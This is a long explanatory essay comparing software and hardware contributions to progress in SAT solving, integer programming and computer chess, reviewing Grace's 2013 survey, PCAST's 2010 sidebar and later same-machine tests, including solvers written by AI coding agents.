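# Surveys of Algorithmic Progress Made Just Before Deep Learning, and How They Held Up

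## What the surveys of 2010 to 2013 set out to measure

Computers solve harder problems than they did a generation ago, partly because the machines are faster and partly because the software is better. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as choosing a chess move or scheduling a factory. Algorithmic progress means better performance from the same amount of computing, through better algorithms or better-written code. Hardware progress means more computing per machine or per dollar.

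Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months, is a well-known measure of hardware progress. Software had no equally well-known measure, and between 2010 and 2013 a few authors looked for figures that might provide one. Two compilations stand out. The shorter is a sidebar of less than a page in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US President from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The longer is Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a technical report of about fifty pages. Grace was then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI.

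Deep learning trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. It took over machine vision from 2012, when a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and it spread to other fields soon after. PCAST wrote before that win, and Grace wrote within a year after it, using records that mostly predate it.

### Separating software from hardware

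Because speedups multiply, a convenient unit of progress is the doubling time, which is how long it takes for speed to double. If a program becomes *S* times faster in *t* years, its doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln *S*. PCAST credited processors with a speedup of about a thousandfold in the fifteen years from 1988 to 2003, or a doubling every year and a half. A program that needs ten percent less time each year takes between six and seven years to double in speed. For deep learning, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that better algorithms for image recognition on ImageNet had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months.

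The cleanest way to isolate the effect of software is to run an old program and a new one on the same computer, on the same problems, and compare the times. Any difference then comes from the programs. But the test requires an old program that still runs, and the result depends on the choice of problems. If the old program cannot finish a problem within the time limit, the speedup on that problem can't be measured exactly.

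For many tasks nobody had run such a test. Grace instead subtracted the approximate contribution of hardware from the total progress, assuming that people used the best machines of their day. Speedups have to be divided rather than subtracted, because the total speedup is the hardware speedup times the software speedup, but ratings can be subtracted directly. Suppose that programs for some game gain 50 rating points a year, that machines double in speed every two years, and that a doubling is worth 50 points. Hardware then accounts for 25 points a year and software for the other 25. But any error in the hardware estimate carries over to the software estimate. If a doubling is actually worth 80 points, software accounts for only 10 points a year.

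Another problem with subtraction is that the gain from a better algorithm often depends on the machine. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes experiments that compared the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the transformer that displaced it. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 6.3 times more computing in a small training run, and 26 times more in a run thirty times larger. Part of that gain exists only because the machines grew, so there is no unique way to split it between software and hardware.

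AI researchers now often multiply the two kinds of progress together to get effective compute, which is physical computing times the gain from better algorithms. They usually measure progress by the computing needed to *train* a model to a given level of ability, whereas the older surveys mostly timed finished programs or rated their play. The modern quantity is no easier to measure, so nobody should expect precise figures from 2013. The estimates that Epoch AI collected for language models range, with their error bars, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

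### Why PCAST and MIRI wanted the numbers

PCAST was reviewing federal spending on research in networking and information technology. The federal budget listed more than $4 billion for this research, but PCAST's members concluded that the country was investing far less in it, because much of the money paid for computing in support of other fields. They estimated that new, potentially transformative research needed at least $1 billion a year.

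The sidebar, headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", is part of PCAST's warning against a costly race for the fastest supercomputer at the expense of basic research. PCAST wrote that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. The evidence was thin, consisting of a production-planning problem from the optimization expert Martin Grötschel, introduced as "just one example", and one further figure of his for a related class of problems. PCAST conceded that improvement in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics was difficult to quantify, since it lay as much in quality as in speed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) cites PCAST's claim as an example of the "bold claims" people make about algorithms.

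A council arguing for research money has little reason to look for an algorithm that did not improve in fifteen years, though this does not make Grötschel's numbers wrong.

MIRI was interested in algorithmic progress because its researchers worried about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good enough to improve AI improves itself, and each improvement helps it find the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about returns on investment (how much more intelligence does an AI gain by applying its intelligence to its own design?) and proposed testing rival answers against the historical record. He also thought that careful projects would most need the smartest researchers if algorithmic advantages were large compared with hardware, and that having the most computing power would matter more if hardware counted for more.

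Yudkowsky's paper made the survey possible, but nobody took up the work unprompted, and MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) records that the institute had to commission it. The aims were to learn something relevant to strategy and to give other researchers a starting point. The review warned that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get evidence strong enough to double the odds on an important strategic question. MIRI (2013) released Grace's report on 2 August 2013, and the final revision dates from 9 December.

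Grace explained how each feature of the record might bear on an intelligence explosion. The rate of improvement suggests a timescale. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an explosion might take about that long. Large jumps would make an abrupt transition more plausible and would help a small group pull ahead. If progress depends heavily on shared ideas, a lone project is less likely to get far ahead of the field. Grace also cautioned that past rates are not strong indicators of later ones, because machines smarter than people would be more productive researchers and would probably attract much more investment.

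### What Grace found

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Mixed integer programming (MIP) means optimizing a linear goal under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected scores. A player rated 50 points higher than an opponent should score about 57 percent, and one rated 500 points higher about 95 percent. A stone is one step of handicap in Go, roughly one amateur rank. Grace counts chess and Go together as one of the six domains.

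| Domain | Rate of improvement | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year in competitions; much faster in retrospective accounts | Little or none in the competitions, which used identical or similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, on very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record number grows by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear; computing power used rose ten-thousandfold in two decades |
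| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half, in examples chosen to show software gains |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubles each year | None; old and new versions ran on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy; some vision tasks recently faster | No estimate |

The SAT entry comes from Grace's summary and looks low beside the detailed results in the same report. In those results, solving time fell by an average of 19 percent a year for industrial and handcrafted problems. For randomly generated problems, the average yearly drop was 12 percent for the quicker ones and 29 percent for the slower ones.

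Grace drew two general conclusions. Gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and algorithms tended to improve in small, frequent steps that formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. The percentages compare numbers of doublings. If hardware made a task about a thousand times faster, or ten doublings, then better algorithms made it faster by another five to ten doublings, a factor of 32 to about a thousand.

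The entries in the table vary more than that range suggests. MIP solvers were improving faster than chips, SAT solvers in competitions were improving much more slowly, and only the entries for chess, Go and physics include a direct estimate that hardware supplied about half of the progress. Progress was also not always smooth. Grace excluded the latest five years from the statement that chess had progressed smoothly, and noted that some releases of MIP software brought more than five times as much improvement as others. On individual SAT problems, the best time sometimes barely changed in two years and sometimes fell to a tiny fraction of what it had been.

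Other writers repeated the summary more than the exceptions. Robin Hanson, an economist who had read a draft, was already asking in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, what common cause could make hardware and algorithms improve at such similar rates. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, still gave the 50 to 100 percent figure. It added the words "with low confidence" and a warning that nobody had updated the findings since 2013, although machine learning had visibly sped up.

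### What Grace warned about

Grace called the report "a collection of first glances" and a preliminary survey. Grace chose the domains partly for convenience, focusing on areas where improvement is easy to measure. Chess and Go programs have ratings, and SAT solvers have a regular competition that publishes its timings, including 78,507 from the 2007 round alone. Plenty of software has no comparable measurements, and its rate of improvement could be quite different.

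This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the cases people measure and report differ systematically from the rest. For example, an author with a case to make picks algorithms that improved quickly. Grace suspected this of both Grötschel's production-planning problem and the physics examples, which came from a document written to promote large-scale simulation. The same suspicion applies to PCAST, whose main example was also Grötschel's. The two compilations therefore agree that software matters a great deal partly because they share a source.

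Even benchmarks used honestly can mislead. Developers work to improve what a benchmark measures, and the things people care about may improve more slowly. In voice recognition, Grace's example, accuracy in one fixed setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which the software works well. Progress on well-defined measures will therefore tend to overstate progress on the things people care about.

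Grace's remedy was to rank assessments planned before the results were known above retrospective ones, and problems singled out early above those picked after some progress. Competitions therefore deserve more trust than histories. Many of the estimates should count as optimistic rather than typical, but they still show roughly how fast progress is in the fast cases. The table gives some support to the ranking, because the SAT records that an expert assembled afterwards to illustrate solvers' progress show much faster gains than the competitions do.

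The shape of a progress curve also depends on the scale. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds only a modest number of Elo points, so the same history can look like accelerating growth in positions examined and steady growth in Elo. Percentages have a similar problem. One more point of accuracy in machine translation is arguably a much bigger improvement at 90 percent than at 30, so "steeply diminishing" progress in machine learning may be less of a slowdown than it sounds.

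Nearly all the data concern outputs, which is the most serious gap given why MIRI commissioned the work. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but could seldom find out. Even when a chess program has a single author, it is hard to tell how many hours the author spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other people's programs. Grace therefore assumed that research effort stays roughly stable over a few years. That is reasonable for describing the past, but in an intelligence explosion research effort would by definition change enormously, and a record of outputs alone cannot show how progress would respond.

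Grace's proposed next steps included keeping better records of research effort, and obtaining the historical programs and running them on modern hardware. Other people had already done something close to the latter for SAT and integer programming.

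## Same-machine tests of solvers: SAT and integer programming

Old and new versions of SAT solvers and integer programming solvers are easier to compare than those of most software. Both kinds of solver read problems from files in standard formats, so a program from the 1990s can often run on the same problem as a current one. If both programs give the right answer, they can be compared on time alone. Researchers in both fields have also collected thousands of test problems, many of them from industry.

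### The SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011

A SAT instance is a list of clauses that must all be true. The clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b" are all satisfied when a and b are both true. If we add "not a or not b", no solution exists, because each of the four possible assignments breaks one of the four clauses. Every extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so modern solvers can only handle formulas with millions of variables by ruling out enormous numbers of assignments at a time.

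Solver authors have competed every year or two since 2002, and Grace used the rounds of 2007, 2009 and 2011. These contained 1,294 different industrial and handcrafted instances, most of which appeared only once. Grace kept the 189 that had solution times in two consecutive rounds and compared their fastest times in those rounds.

The times span about six orders of magnitude, so the few slowest instances would dominate a plain total. Grace therefore divided the new time by the old time for each instance and averaged the ratios, which counted every instance equally. The average was 0.65, meaning that instances took on average 35 percent less time after two years, or 19 percent less per year (0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.65). But some instances became trivial, about six percent hardly changed, and a few took two to ten times longer than before.

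Times also fell faster in the second interval, by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011 compared with 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009. The organizers used identical machines in 2007 and 2009, so only the 13 percent figure comes from a true same-machine test. In 2011 they switched to a newer processor with a slightly slower clock, four times as much cache and sixteen times as much memory, which may explain some of the difference. Grace thought the change was probably too small to explain the gap, but *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) points out that large caches usually help SAT solvers. The earlier interval also has more data, with 138 comparisons against 51, which pulls the overall figure of 19 percent towards the slower rate. Compounding the two rates over their intervals gives a ratio of 0.31 over four years, a fall of about 25 percent a year.

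The organizers draw new random formulas for each round from the same distributions, so Grace could not compare times on the same formula. Instead, for each of 25 types of random problem, Grace compared the times for a fairly quick instance (the 25th percentile) and a fairly slow one (the 75th percentile) across rounds. The median would have been useless because about half of the formulas are satisfiable, the satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones take very different amounts of time, and the median can fall in either group. Times fell by 12 percent a year at the 25th percentile and 29 percent at the 75th.

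The random formulas also help check whether authors improved their results by tuning solvers to the test problems. Competition problems are public, so authors can tune their solvers to formulas that might be reused, but not to random formulas that haven't been generated yet. Grace argued that tuning could not matter much, because performance had improved more on random problems than on the others. That was the case at the 75th percentile but not at the 25th, so tuning may well have contributed to the 19 percent.

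Solve times fell faster on harder problems. Among the industrial and handcrafted instances, they fell 9 percent per year for those that originally took less than a second, 14 percent for those that took between one and a hundred seconds, and 24 percent for those that took longer. Among the quicker random instances, types that had taken less than a second got slower, while types that had taken over a hundred seconds needed only about an eighth of the time two years later. Luck exaggerates the contrast, because a formula on which every solver happened to do badly in the first year is placed in the slow group and then seems to improve a lot, while one on which they happened to do well is placed in the fast group and seems to get worse. The random instances showed no such pattern at the 75th percentile.

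Most of these results are above the "5–15% per year" in Grace's summary. The gap is larger if "performance" means speed, since a program that needs 19 percent less time is 24 percent faster. The range fits the 2007–2009 interval somewhat better, when industrial and handcrafted instances improved by 13 percent and the quicker random ones by 6 percent, but the slower random ones still improved by 23 percent. The detailed results are a better guide than the summary, and they imply that speed doubled every two to six years, depending on the kind of problem.

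They also leave out progress on instances that no program could solve in the earlier round. Those instances have no earlier time to divide by, so they can't be included in the average.

### Formulas chosen with hindsight

Grace reprints records assembled by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher and co-author of the 1996 solver Grasp, in which that kind of progress accounts for most of the improvement. A formula named bf1355-638 took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The solvers of 1994 failed to solve three other formulas within 3,000 seconds, but by 1996 none of the three took more than twelve seconds. It is unclear what hardware Marques-Silva used, but computers did not improve enough between 1994 and 1996 to explain the 16,000-fold speedup on bf1355-638 by themselves.

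Later tests by Marques-Silva, with five solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine formulas, show the same pattern. The time needed to solve a formula typically drops once from hopeless to modest, and most of the improvement comes with that drop or soon after.

Marques-Silva wanted to illustrate fast progress, and with hindsight could pick formulas whose solving time fell sharply within the period. The organizers of the 2007 competition could not know which formulas would become easy by 2009, so the average for their formulas includes some that did and many that did not. Marques-Silva did include two formulas, out of nine, that none of the five solvers could solve.

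The choice of period also matters. Older SAT solvers used backtracking. They guessed a value for a variable, followed the consequences, and undid the last guess when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s, conflict-driven clause learning took over. At each contradiction, the solver works out which combination of guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination in the rest of the search. Grasp already did this. Records that begin in 1994 include the switch, whereas by 2007 the leading solvers had used clause learning for years.

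After 2003, progress was slow even on the hand-picked formulas. Three of them were still fairly hard for Minisat, a 2003 solver, and the 2008 solver Picosat cut their solving times by the equivalent of 6 to 17 percent a year. Picosat was slower than Minisat on the four easier formulas. Three formulas are not much evidence, but these rates are close to those from the competitions, which suggests that the difference in years covered explains at least part of the gap between the hand-picked and competition results.

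### CPLEX, Gurobi and a production plan

An integer programming solver starts by ignoring the requirement for whole numbers, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. If the answer is to send 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most two trucks and another with at least three. It keeps splitting in this way and discards any version that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Most of the progress has come from keeping this tree of subproblems small. Solvers simplify the problem before they start, look for good plans early, and add constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

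Grace's main evidence concerns CPLEX, a commercial solver first released in 1988. Robert Bixby, its original developer, reported tests of versions 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) on 1,852 real-world problems, apparently all run at one time on the same hardware. These problems remained from a library of 2,791 after duplicates, many problems considered too easy and a few considered too hard were removed. Grace estimates a yearly doubling from the gains between versions.

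A different comparison of the same two versions gave a much smaller speedup. Lodi (2010) found CPLEX 11.0 about 68 times faster than version 1.2, on average over 1,734 problems, as reported by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. If its speed had doubled every year for sixteen years, it would have been about 65,000 times faster.

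The discrepancy probably comes from how testers count problems that the old version could not solve. Version 1.2, from 1991, solved only 15 percent of the 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds, and version 11.0 solved 67 percent. Testers usually record a program that runs out of time as if it had finished at the limit. A problem that would have taken version 1.2 a century then counts as a little over eight hours, and the average speedup comes out too low. Comparing each version only with the next one and multiplying the gains reduces this error, because neighbouring versions fail on more of the same problems. But multiplying also compounds any small bias in favour of the newer version, such as tuning on the test problems, with every release. The true speedup for a typical problem probably lies between 68 and 65,000, which is a wide range for a figure that people quote as a rate of progress.

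Other studies of CPLEX, which Koch and colleagues also summarize, found uneven progress. Version 8.0 (2002) was about 12 times faster than version 5.0 (1997) on 758 problems. Over the next decade, twice as long a period, the gain was smaller, with version 12.5 (2012) less than five times faster than version 8.0 on 2,928 problems. As with SAT, hard problems gained far more than the rest. On those that took version 5.0 more than 27 hours, version 8.0 was on average 528 times faster.

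The tests of Gurobi cover less than a year. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bixby founded the company in 2008 with Zonghao Gu and Edward Rothberg. Its developers, who were also selling the product, compared version 1.0 (May 2009) with versions 2.0 (October 2009) and 3.0 (April 2010). Speed improved on problems of every size, but by less from 2.0 to 3.0 than from 1.0 to 2.0. A new program usually has easy improvements left to make, so gains in its first year are a poor guide to its long-run progress.

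The main example in PCAST's sidebar is Martin Grötschel's production-planning problem, which would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. PCAST attributed this 43-million-fold speedup to a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Grace calculated that the better algorithms roughly doubled the speed of solving the problem every year for fifteen years. The 82-year figure must be an estimate, since nobody ran the 1988 program for that long.

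One chosen problem cannot represent a whole field, even if the arithmetic is sound. Grace also cites Bixby's figures for a whole class of linear programs. Better algorithms made these 3,300 times faster over an unstated period before 2004. Hardware became 1,600 times faster in the same period, so it must have been about as long as Grötschel's, perhaps a little longer. The algorithmic speedup for Grötschel's problem was thirteen times as large as for the class. Bixby's figures show little further improvement between 2004 and 2011.

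Koch and colleagues list nine integer programming problems with the time that an old solver needed on an old computer and a new solver on a new one. The total gain ranges from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold, so an author could support nearly any claim about the speed of progress by choosing problems from this list. The choice of problem also matters when comparing solvers of the same age. Around 2010, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average speed, but on a single problem the fastest could be a thousand times faster than the slowest.

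### New solvers on old computers, and the reverse

Fichte and colleagues ran SAT solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and compared them with solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 running on a computer bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
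|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Best of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Best of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The teams tie at 124 if a formula counts as solved when any solver on the team solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT. The averages support that conclusion, but it is slightly generous given the tie.

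The last two rows of the table also show how much hardware and software progress depend on each other. Starting from 87 solved formulas, new hardware alone adds 37, new software alone adds 37, and the two together add 111. A third of the joint gain appears only when new solvers run on new machines, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Solvers varied a lot in how much they gained from newer hardware. Twenty years of hardware progress let siege solve 56 more formulas and Grasp three more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition and did best on the new computer, did worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

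All three of the old solvers already learned clauses from conflicts, so the contest doesn't measure the effect of clause learning, the biggest change in method. To test that, Fichte and colleagues ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to illustrate different periods. Knuth's plain backtracking solver solved 4 formulas on the 2019 computer, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 on the 1999 computer. In this comparison, clause learning helped more than twenty years of hardware improvements, although the backtracking solver solved 45 formulas on the 2019 computer when a program simplified them first.

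The choice of formulas limits what we can conclude from this test. Fichte and colleagues needed formulas that would fit in an old computer's memory and that old solvers had some chance of solving. They used a set drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and avoided the huge formulas of recent years, on which new solvers might have had a larger advantage. They could also test only the old solvers that were still available and would run. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, another well-known solver, would not run on any recent system.

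Lars Kotthoff's analysis for the AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, covers a shorter period in finer detail. It compares the top, median and bottom solvers from each competition between 2016 and 2020, all running on the same hardware and the same 400 formulas. The best solvers hardly improved from 2016 to 2018, then improved greatly in 2019 and 2020. The median solver of 2019 beat every earlier winner. All the formulas came from the 2020 competition, which may have slightly favored the later solvers. Even so, the pattern resembles the uneven gains of 13 and 36 percent that Grace found a decade earlier, and progress in SAT solving does not look very smooth over periods of two or three years.

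Kissat won in 2020 almost entirely because its data structures and code were more efficient. Other solvers introduced new search strategies but did not win. Kotthoff judged that both kinds of improvement had mattered equally.

### Fifty-fold in twenty years

For integer programming, Koch and colleagues did almost exactly the experiment that Grace had proposed. They ran three commercial solvers from 2000 to 2003 and five from 2017 to 2020 on the same modern desktop computer, and kept each generation's best time on each problem.

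Koch and colleagues measured hardware separately, with a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed in twenty years. They report in their slides that this code took an average of 1,146 seconds on sixteen problems on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on the modern computer, so hardware had become about twenty times faster. When they kept all the processor's cores busy, the gain was only half as large.

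On the same hardware, the new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs and about fifty times faster on integer programs. Grace inferred that speed had doubled every year for the CPLEX versions up to 2007. At that rate, solvers would have become about a million (2^20) times faster in twenty years. The fiftyfold speedup measured on integer programs is only between five and six doublings.

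| Comparison | Period | Average gain from software | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's production plan | 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 1.0 years |
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1991–2007 | 68-fold | 2.6 years |
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12-fold | 1.4 years |
| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Best integer programming solvers | about 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 3.5 years |
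| Best linear programming solvers | about 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 6.3 years |
| SAT, repeated competition instances | 2007–2011 | 1.5-fold every two years | 3.2 years |

The SAT row is not quite comparable with the others. The integer programming averages are geometric means of speedups, which give more weight to very large improvements than Grace's average of time ratios does. If one problem does not improve and another becomes a hundred times faster, the geometric mean is a tenfold speedup, but Grace's method gives an average time ratio of just over a half, or about a twofold speedup. Averaging the SAT results in the way usual for integer programming would give a larger speedup.

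Koch and colleagues say that the factor of fifty is a considerable underestimate, because it covers only the 105 of 339 problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. In the most recent collection, MIPLIB 2017, the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 problems within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830, but Koch and colleagues reject that number because it depends entirely on the time limit set for the old program. In their own data, the new solvers are 37 times faster on MIPLIB 2017 if the limit is one hour and a failure counts as one hour. With a limit of 24 hours, they are 335 times faster. If a failure counts as a hundred times the limit, which some scoring schemes allow, the factor becomes 8,125.

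Even 8,125 is less than a hundredth of a million. Results on the problems that both generations could solve suggest a much slower pace than yearly doubling. The old solvers might have needed thousands of years for some of the 149 problems, which would make the true average higher than any of these numbers, but nobody has measured that.

Fifty might also be too high. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers have tuned their solvers heavily on the MIPLIB collections. On integer programs, the old solvers could use only one processor core, while the new ones could use up to eight, with the better result counting. Extra cores are hardware, but old code barely benefits from them until someone redesigns the algorithm, so the gain counts as software progress in the experiment.

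According to Koch and colleagues, an integer programming problem tends to go through stages. At first no solver can solve it, and the first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. For a while after that, algorithms and hardware both reduce the solving time. Once the problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. This would explain why the hard instances gained most in every one of these studies, and why the averages vary so much. A test set will show rapid progress if it is full of problems in the middle of this process, but very little if its problems are easy or too hard for any solver.

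More computing power would not have helped the old solvers much, since giving them a day per problem instead of two hours let them solve only 14 more. Koch and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from better algorithms, because each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems than the last, but they found that every release still brought significant gains. Five problems from the 2003 collection remained unsolved despite substantial efforts.

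### Graphics processors and solvers written by AI

Graphics processors (GPUs), the hardware behind most recent AI, have had a mixed reception in optimization. A GPU applies the same operation to many numbers at once. The standard methods for linear programming spend much of their time on huge tables made up mostly of zeros, with the other numbers scattered irregularly, and GPUs handle such tables poorly. Huang and colleagues describe a program called cuPDLP that avoids this problem by using a different method, which approaches the answer through many simple steps that a GPU can carry out in parallel. A version rewritten in C reached the top of a well-known public benchmark for linear programming, and it has clear advantages over the standard methods on extremely large problems.

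Its answers are less precise, with a typical tolerance of about one part in ten thousand. Integer programming benefits less from GPUs, because each branch of the search tree may need a different computation, and GPUs work best on thousands of identical ones. Huang and colleagues wrote that most of the mainstream commercial solvers had yet to use GPUs, citing a 2023 statement from Gurobi. They describe machine learning as an addition to existing solvers. Most of these solvers still rely on branch and bound, the splitting procedure from the 1950s.

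AI has started to write SAT solvers. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note that the winner of the 2025 SAT competition, AE-Kissat-MAB, came from a project that used large language models to improve an existing solver. In their own experiments, published in September 2026, they asked a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas, such as those produced by a particular verification tool. The agent could practise on 80 percent of the formulas in a family, and the rest were used for testing.

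Green and colleagues did this for 189 families (unrelated to Grace's 189 instances). For each family, they compared the new solver with whichever of the four competition winners from 2023 to 2026 had done best on the practice formulas. The specialized solvers scored 12 times better on average, or 5 times better counting the time to check their answers. They won on 121 families. A solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

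These are ratios of scores, not pure speedups. A solver that failed to finish within 600 seconds scored 1,200, so a different time limit would have produced a different ratio, as it did for integer programming. At the rate of improvement in the competitions from 2007 to 2011, a fivefold speedup would have taken roughly seven to eight years. But the competition solvers had to accept any formula, while most of the specialized ones quickly quit on formulas outside their own family.

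Green and colleagues found that the agents combined known techniques from the literature rather than inventing new algorithms, and often worked out what problem a formula had originally described. For example, one family of formulas encodes the question of whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard. The specialized solver detects the chessboard in the clauses and proves that there are too many rooks for the rows, without searching through assignments. More than half of the specialized solvers still used clause learning, usually alongside another technique.

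Evidence of faster progress in general-purpose solvers is weaker. Green and colleagues built a general-purpose solver from over a hundred of their prototypes, and it won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, though they list another program as that year's overall winner. They also report that, of the four solvers compared, the 2024 overall winner was best on 32 percent of problem families, the 2025 winner on about 31 percent and the 2026 winner on 21 percent. If general-purpose solvers were improving quickly on all kinds of problems, the newest winner should have come first most often.

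So AI has taken over some of the programmer's work, but the resulting programs are still solvers of a familiar kind. This works so well here partly because nobody has to trust the AI. A proposed assignment is easy to check, and a solver that reports that no assignment exists must supply a proof that a separate, formally verified program can confirm. Checking takes time, however. In one family of problems, the specialized solver was 917 times better than the competition winners before checking time was counted and almost four times worse afterward, because its proofs were quick to write but very slow to verify.

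Green and colleagues also installed specialized solvers in five real systems, for tasks such as comparing circuits and resolving dependencies between software packages. On new tasks, the specialized solvers beat the existing tools in two of the five systems. Some of the other systems had advantages that the test formulas did not capture. They accepted their solvers' answers without requiring proofs, reused work from one query to the next, or avoided translating the problem into SAT.

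## Chess rating lists

A SAT solver has a finishing time, but a chess engine (a program that plays chess) can only win, draw or lose. People therefore measure an engine's strength by having it play other engines, and they summarize the results as Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points in a hundred games, for example by winning 52 and drawing 48.

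Adding 100 points to every rating on a list would not change the predicted result of any game, so a rating of 3,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings on the same list.

### How volunteers rate engines

Grace relied mainly on three lists, all run by hobbyists: the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT) and the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Testers play a new engine against engines already on the list, and a statistical program then finds the ratings that best fit all the results. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) includes a CCRL list based on 1.4 million games among 3,092 programs. The rating of an engine with about a thousand games has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way.

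The lists treat hardware differently. CCRL's testers own different computers, so they adjust the thinking time to match one reference machine, giving each engine less time on a faster computer. The reference machine is now an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). A higher rating therefore reflects better software, except where testers list an engine separately with more processor cores.

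SSDF rates each program together with the machine it runs on. The test computers logged in SSDF (2019) range from a 200 MHz Pentium to an eight-core 3.6 GHz Ryzen. Entries for old programs on old machines stay on the list when the association buys new computers, so the top rating reflects both hardware and software.

### Fifty points a year and hardware's share

The figure of fifty Elo points a year comes mostly from SSDF. The top rating on the SSDF list rose fairly smoothly from 1,827 at the end of 1985 to 2,935 at the end of 2007. Grace had less evidence for the earlier decades. A 1994 magazine article by L. Stephen Coles gave a rate of about forty points a year since 1960, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had compiled ratings of famous programs from a book, a museum report and Wikipedia.

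To estimate how much of this came from hardware, Grace needed to know how many Elo points a faster computer adds. An engine looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and each extra level of the tree is one more move by one side. A typical position offers around 35 legal moves, but engines can skip so many branches that searching one level deeper takes only about six times as long. David Levy and Monty Newborn give that estimate in a 1991 book. They also describe a 1970s experiment in which Ken Thompson played versions of the engine Belle that differed only in search depth against each other. Between 1,400 and 2,000 Elo, each extra level added about 200 points. Above 2,000, the gain per level shrank, but Grace found no figure for how fast.

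A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, as PCAST assumed, hardware alone would have added about 52 points a year, which is all of the observed progress. Levy and Newborn thought extra search depth could account for the whole rise from 1978 to 1989. Grace found this implausible because it would mean software contributed nothing. For most of those years, the best engines were also already rated above 2,000, where extra levels should have been worth less.

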